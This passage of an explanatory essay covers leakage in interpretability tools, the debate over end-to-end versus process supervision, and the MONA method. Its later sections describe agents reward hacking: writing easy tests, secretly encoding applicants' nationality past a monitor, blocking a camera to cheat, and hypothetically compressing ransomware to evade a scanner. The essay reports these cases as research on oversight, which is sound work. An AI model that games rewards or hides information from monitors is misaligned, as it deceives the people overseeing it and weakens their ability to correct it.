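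Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect such codes. It is a separate predictor trained on random selections, in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being shown. It learns what can be predicted from the pixels themselves and is never trained on the selector's choices. To prevent the codes, they built REAL-X, which trains its own predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to do well with that predictor. The selector still learns from the final score, but the two can't develop a code because the predictor doesn't adapt to the selector. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both stages jointly.

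| Method | Stages trained jointly? | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Yes | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Yes | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Yes | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | No | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The figure for L2X is rough because EVAL-X was trained on random selections, which almost never leave exactly one pixel. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is more informative. Their own accuracies are almost equal, but REAL-X keeps far more of its accuracy when an independent predictor evaluates the selections.

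On synthetic data with a deciding factor like troponin, REAL-X selected that factor every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X, though fewer than L2X. For chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Across 50 images, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

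Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, think REAL-X is an improvement but doesn't fix the underlying problem. In their example, two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the answer is their sum.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
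| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A predictor that knows this rule is always right, even though it sees fewer than one feature on average. On its own, the fact that feature 1 equals 1 leaves the answer equally likely to be 1 or 2. The predictor gets the rest of the information from which features, if any, it is shown.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it reveals. REAL-X does not meet this condition, because its selector uses the whole input to make each selection. Even without encoding its prediction in the choice of pixels, the selector could pick the pixels that best support that prediction and leave out those that count against it.

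Their alternative, SUWR, reveals features of the input in rounds. The first choice is the same for every input, and each later choice depends only on what the selector has already revealed. Once it reveals a feature, it can't hide it again. In the example, it would have to reveal both features to be sure of the answer. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this procedure has no leakage, and they report that it is about as accurate as the best existing methods while revealing few features.

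### Training an interpretability tool on the model's output

L2X and INVASE are interpretability tools trained end to end. Their failure doesn't mean that such training is always a mistake, because an explanation should be about what affects the output, which a tool trained without regard to the output may miss.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a language model's internal signals as combinations of a few features, which researchers hope to match with recognisable ideas. They are usually trained to reconstruct the signal accurately, but a more accurate reconstruction can change the model's output more. Suppose the signal is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number, which they multiply by 5 to give an output of 5. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but changes the output to 0, while (8, 1) has a squared error of 4 and leaves the output unchanged.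 The usual objective therefore scores (10, 0) as better. Researchers can instead insert the reconstruction into the model and train the autoencoder to preserve the output. Under that objective, (8, 1) scores better.

An autoencoder judged only by the output could reach the right answer through features that play no part in the original model, which is the same risk that L2X exposed. Researchers can guard against this by also comparing the signals in later layers, and by checking whether changing a feature has the predicted effect in the original model.

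Espinosa Zarlenga requires that information about a concept sit in a known place, and he likens the search for autoencoder features that each respond to one idea to this requirement. One of his experiments suggests that training on the final output can help to put the information there. He chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network that had no loss for predicting concepts. During training, he sometimes overwrote those neurons with the true concept values and trained the network to predict the right species from them. Afterwards, correcting the neurons improved the network's answers, and the neurons' own values indicated the concepts with a score of 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for the independent model. His explanation is that it was simpler for the network to store each concept where the true value would appear than to store it somewhere else as well.

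## Should some stages be shielded from the final metric?

Engineers who want an early stage to keep its meaning can shield it from the final metric, but they lose any improvements that optimising the stage for that metric would have brought. Writers on AI disagree about whether this trade is worthwhile, and about whether a company with competitors would ever make it.

### The case for optimising everything

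The writer Gwern argues against such limits in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay compares "tool AIs", which only answer questions, with "agent AIs", which choose actions. Learning itself involves choices, such as which examples to study, how long to compute on a hard input and which network design to use. Gwern therefore expects a system that makes these choices itself to give better answers than one whose designers fixed them in advance.

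Choosing data shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a model must find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With labelled examples at random positions, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the point to within 0.001. If it can choose the positions, ten are enough, because each label at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind.

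Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions. The same reasoning applies to pipelines, because joint training could in principle reach any setting that stage-wise training finds. But the proof concerns the best system that exists, and training may not find it. In Glasmachers' stacks of copying modules, a perfect solution existed, but joint training usually failed to find it. Gwern accepts that the extra flexibility makes a system harder to build, uses up data and can require much more computation, but expects the more flexible system to perform better in the end.

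Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a similar conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computation became cheaper. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

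These examples support replacing hand-written stages with learned ones, but they provide little evidence on whether to train the learned stages jointly. A retriever trained on labelled passages relies on learning and computation as much as one trained on final answers.

One reply to Gwern is that most of a modern system's ability comes from predicting fixed data. On this view, a pretrained language model is an "intelligence forklift". Pretraining took about 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, and the training that turned it into a chatbot was a small addition. Even on this view, people will build agents and find them useful. However, 99.9% is a rough figure for a 2022 model, and somebody still has to choose the pretraining text. DataRater made that choice using a held-out score, and Gwern expects systems to take over decisions of this kind.

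### The case for judging each step

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature reviews, argue for process supervision. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because anyone had launched a thousand similar telescopes and kept the design that succeeded most often.

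A system that answers questions could be built in any of three ways. Under outcome supervision, one network learns to turn questions into answers, perhaps with a retriever trained jointly. Under process supervision, separate networks write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them, and each learns from human examples or feedback on its own task. A mixed design keeps the separate steps but trains the query-writing network on ratings of the final answer.

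Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single metric. They object that such training "messes with the meaning of the components", so that people can no longer interpret them separately. They also argue against training on final results. For some important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, the results arrive too late to learn from. A sufficiently capable system may also find it easier to deceive the people who measure the results than to do the task.

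They expect strong pressure to optimise most systems end to end, but suggest that a process-based system could resist it. One component would review every proposed change and reject any that improved the overall score by making another component's role unclear. But the system's owners would have to want this rule, and they would face the same pressure to raise the score. In Gwern's example of that pressure, a human check takes half the time needed for each trading decision, so even infinitely fast software could only double the speed.

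Reusable modules may give companies a better reason to keep stages separate. A maker of robot arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network through a shared way of describing objects. If 20 products use the same vision network, each bears only a twentieth of its training cost. This advantage depends on training costing more than running the finished system. It is also unclear whether people can still tell what a module does after each customer has fine-tuned it for a different product.

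Another objection is that a complicated process may be no easier to understand than a learned system. Knowing what outcome a network learned to produce, and in what conditions, may help an engineer predict its failures better than reading thousands of lines of code would. Engineers can also search automatically for inputs that make a network fail, so they might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome more carefully. This argument is strongest when the system meets the same conditions in use as in training. In unfamiliar conditions, good past results on the outcome are a poor guide to what the system will do, and knowing the steps becomes more valuable.

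### Ways to shield a stage

Freezing a stage means fixing its weights while the other stages continue to learn. Its response to any given input stays the same, so what an engineer knew about the stage before training still holds. But earlier stages can learn to send it whatever inputs lead to a high final score. In *Search-R1*, the search engine stayed fixed while the model learned to write queries that worked well with it. That was the goal, but the same process could teach a model to write text that a frozen safety filter wrongly approves. A frozen stage also can't adapt when its neighbours improve.

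If the gradient is blocked after a stage, that stage can still learn, but only from a separate loss of its own. The next stage receives its output as usual, but the software treats that output as a constant when it calculates slopes. In the earlier two-stage backpropagation example, the slope of the loss was −1 for the first stage's multiplier and −6 for the second's. A block between the stages would change the −1 to 0 and leave the −6 unchanged.

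A block can also protect the model that computes the score, instead of the stage being scored. In REAL-X, the selector learns from the final score, but the predictor that scores its choices never adapts to them.

Intermediate losses, like those on UniAD's detection and prediction networks, give weaker protection. They need labels for each stage, and training on the final metric can still shift a stage's output away from its stated meaning or leak extra information into it.

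The drawback of process supervision is that a person or another model must be able to judge what each step contributes. A useful step gets no reward if the judge can't identify why it is useful.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

Engineers can also shield the tools that check the stages, rather than the stages themselves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent trained to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the engineers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

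Reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and answers alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Training pressure can make this reasoning less informative, for example by rewarding a model for leaving out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI normally keeps automated graders from seeing the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but graders accidentally scored it in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

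A test can shape a system even if it never contributes to a gradient or a reward. Suppose a company deploys only models that pass a test. Out of every 100 training runs, 10 produce a sound model, 85 produce a model with a fault the test catches, and 5 produce a model with a fault the test misses.

| Company's procedure | Chance of deploying a faulty model |
|---|---|
| Train once and give up if the model fails | 5% |
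| Try up to 10 runs and stop at the first pass | 27% |
| Keep training new models until one passes | 33% |

The test catches the same share of faults in each case. But every retry gives the company another chance to produce a fault that the test misses. Retrying therefore optimises against the test by selection, and Goodhart's law applies to any test used this way. Similarly, Stuhlmüller and Byun count a search over network designs as outcome supervision when it keeps the design with the lowest validation loss.

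Selection is a weaker pressure than training directly on the test. Choosing one of 40 runs conveys at most about 5.3 bits of information about the test, whereas thousands of gradient steps can convey far more. The test is still worth using, because 90% of models in this example would be faulty without it. To limit the damage, a company can find out why a model failed before retraining, count its attempts, and confirm the final choice with a second test not used in the search.

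### How MONA limits an agent's foresight

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It extends process supervision to agents that act over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow it. MONA trains an action a, taken in situation s, only on

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still make long plans, but training rewards only the plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

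MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through a combination of steps that would not earn it separately. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes code to pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0 for being correct, but the code earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the total, which is 2.0 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 1.0 either way, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easy. It would have a reason to write thorough tests only if a forecast favoured them.

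Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Another language model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. Across ten runs of each, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the higher measured reward, but MONA's code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

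In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent could therefore score higher by secretly passing nationality to the decision step.

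Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that did this while almost never triggering the monitor. In one example, the applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent's summary presented these figures as a sign of low debt. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect the MONA agents' scores. The MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents, but about as well as possible without using nationality.

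Penalising mentions of nationality probably didn't teach the agents to hide it. When the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions in one run by reversing the sign of the monitor's score, the agents still encoded nationality secretly. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewards from a later step can produce a hidden code, but weak evidence that training against a monitor does so.

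The researchers also tested a forecast that used a frozen copy of the decision-maker. They gave it each rewritten application and used the quality of its decision as the approval score. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. The agent could still adapt to the decision-maker, even though freezing stopped the decision-maker from adapting in return.

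The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a block entering the hole. An agent can cheat by using one block to obstruct the camera, then pushing both blocks into the hole for 2 points. Agents trained with MONA did not learn to cheat, but agents trained on rewards from many steps ahead did. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, agents needed to take more future steps into account to perform well. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without cheating. However, the original forecasts were unusually helpful because the researchers had calculated them from an agent that already behaved as intended.

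### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximise the total. This can improve the real result when the measure is faulty, as in the programming experiment, but a lower score on an accurate measure means a worse result. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have expected the move to turn out badly, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move.

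The loss could be large in ordinary work too. Suppose an agent that has spent weeks designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. The question could be important or a waste of time, and an overseer who has not followed the project can't easily tell which. The overseer might have to repeat much of the agent's work to reward the right question over thousands of similar ones. Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that MONA could still produce agents that perform better than people, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

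Better forecasts can also bring the original problem back. An overseer could consult a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether an agent's action will lead to a high reward. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the code. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and uses it as the approval score has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

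MONA also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent can write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. An agent can also mislead the overseer about the value of its next action, since the overseer's forecast of that value is part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, though they don't know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended improving monitoring before turning to MONA, except where developers could not accept even a low rate of hidden failures.
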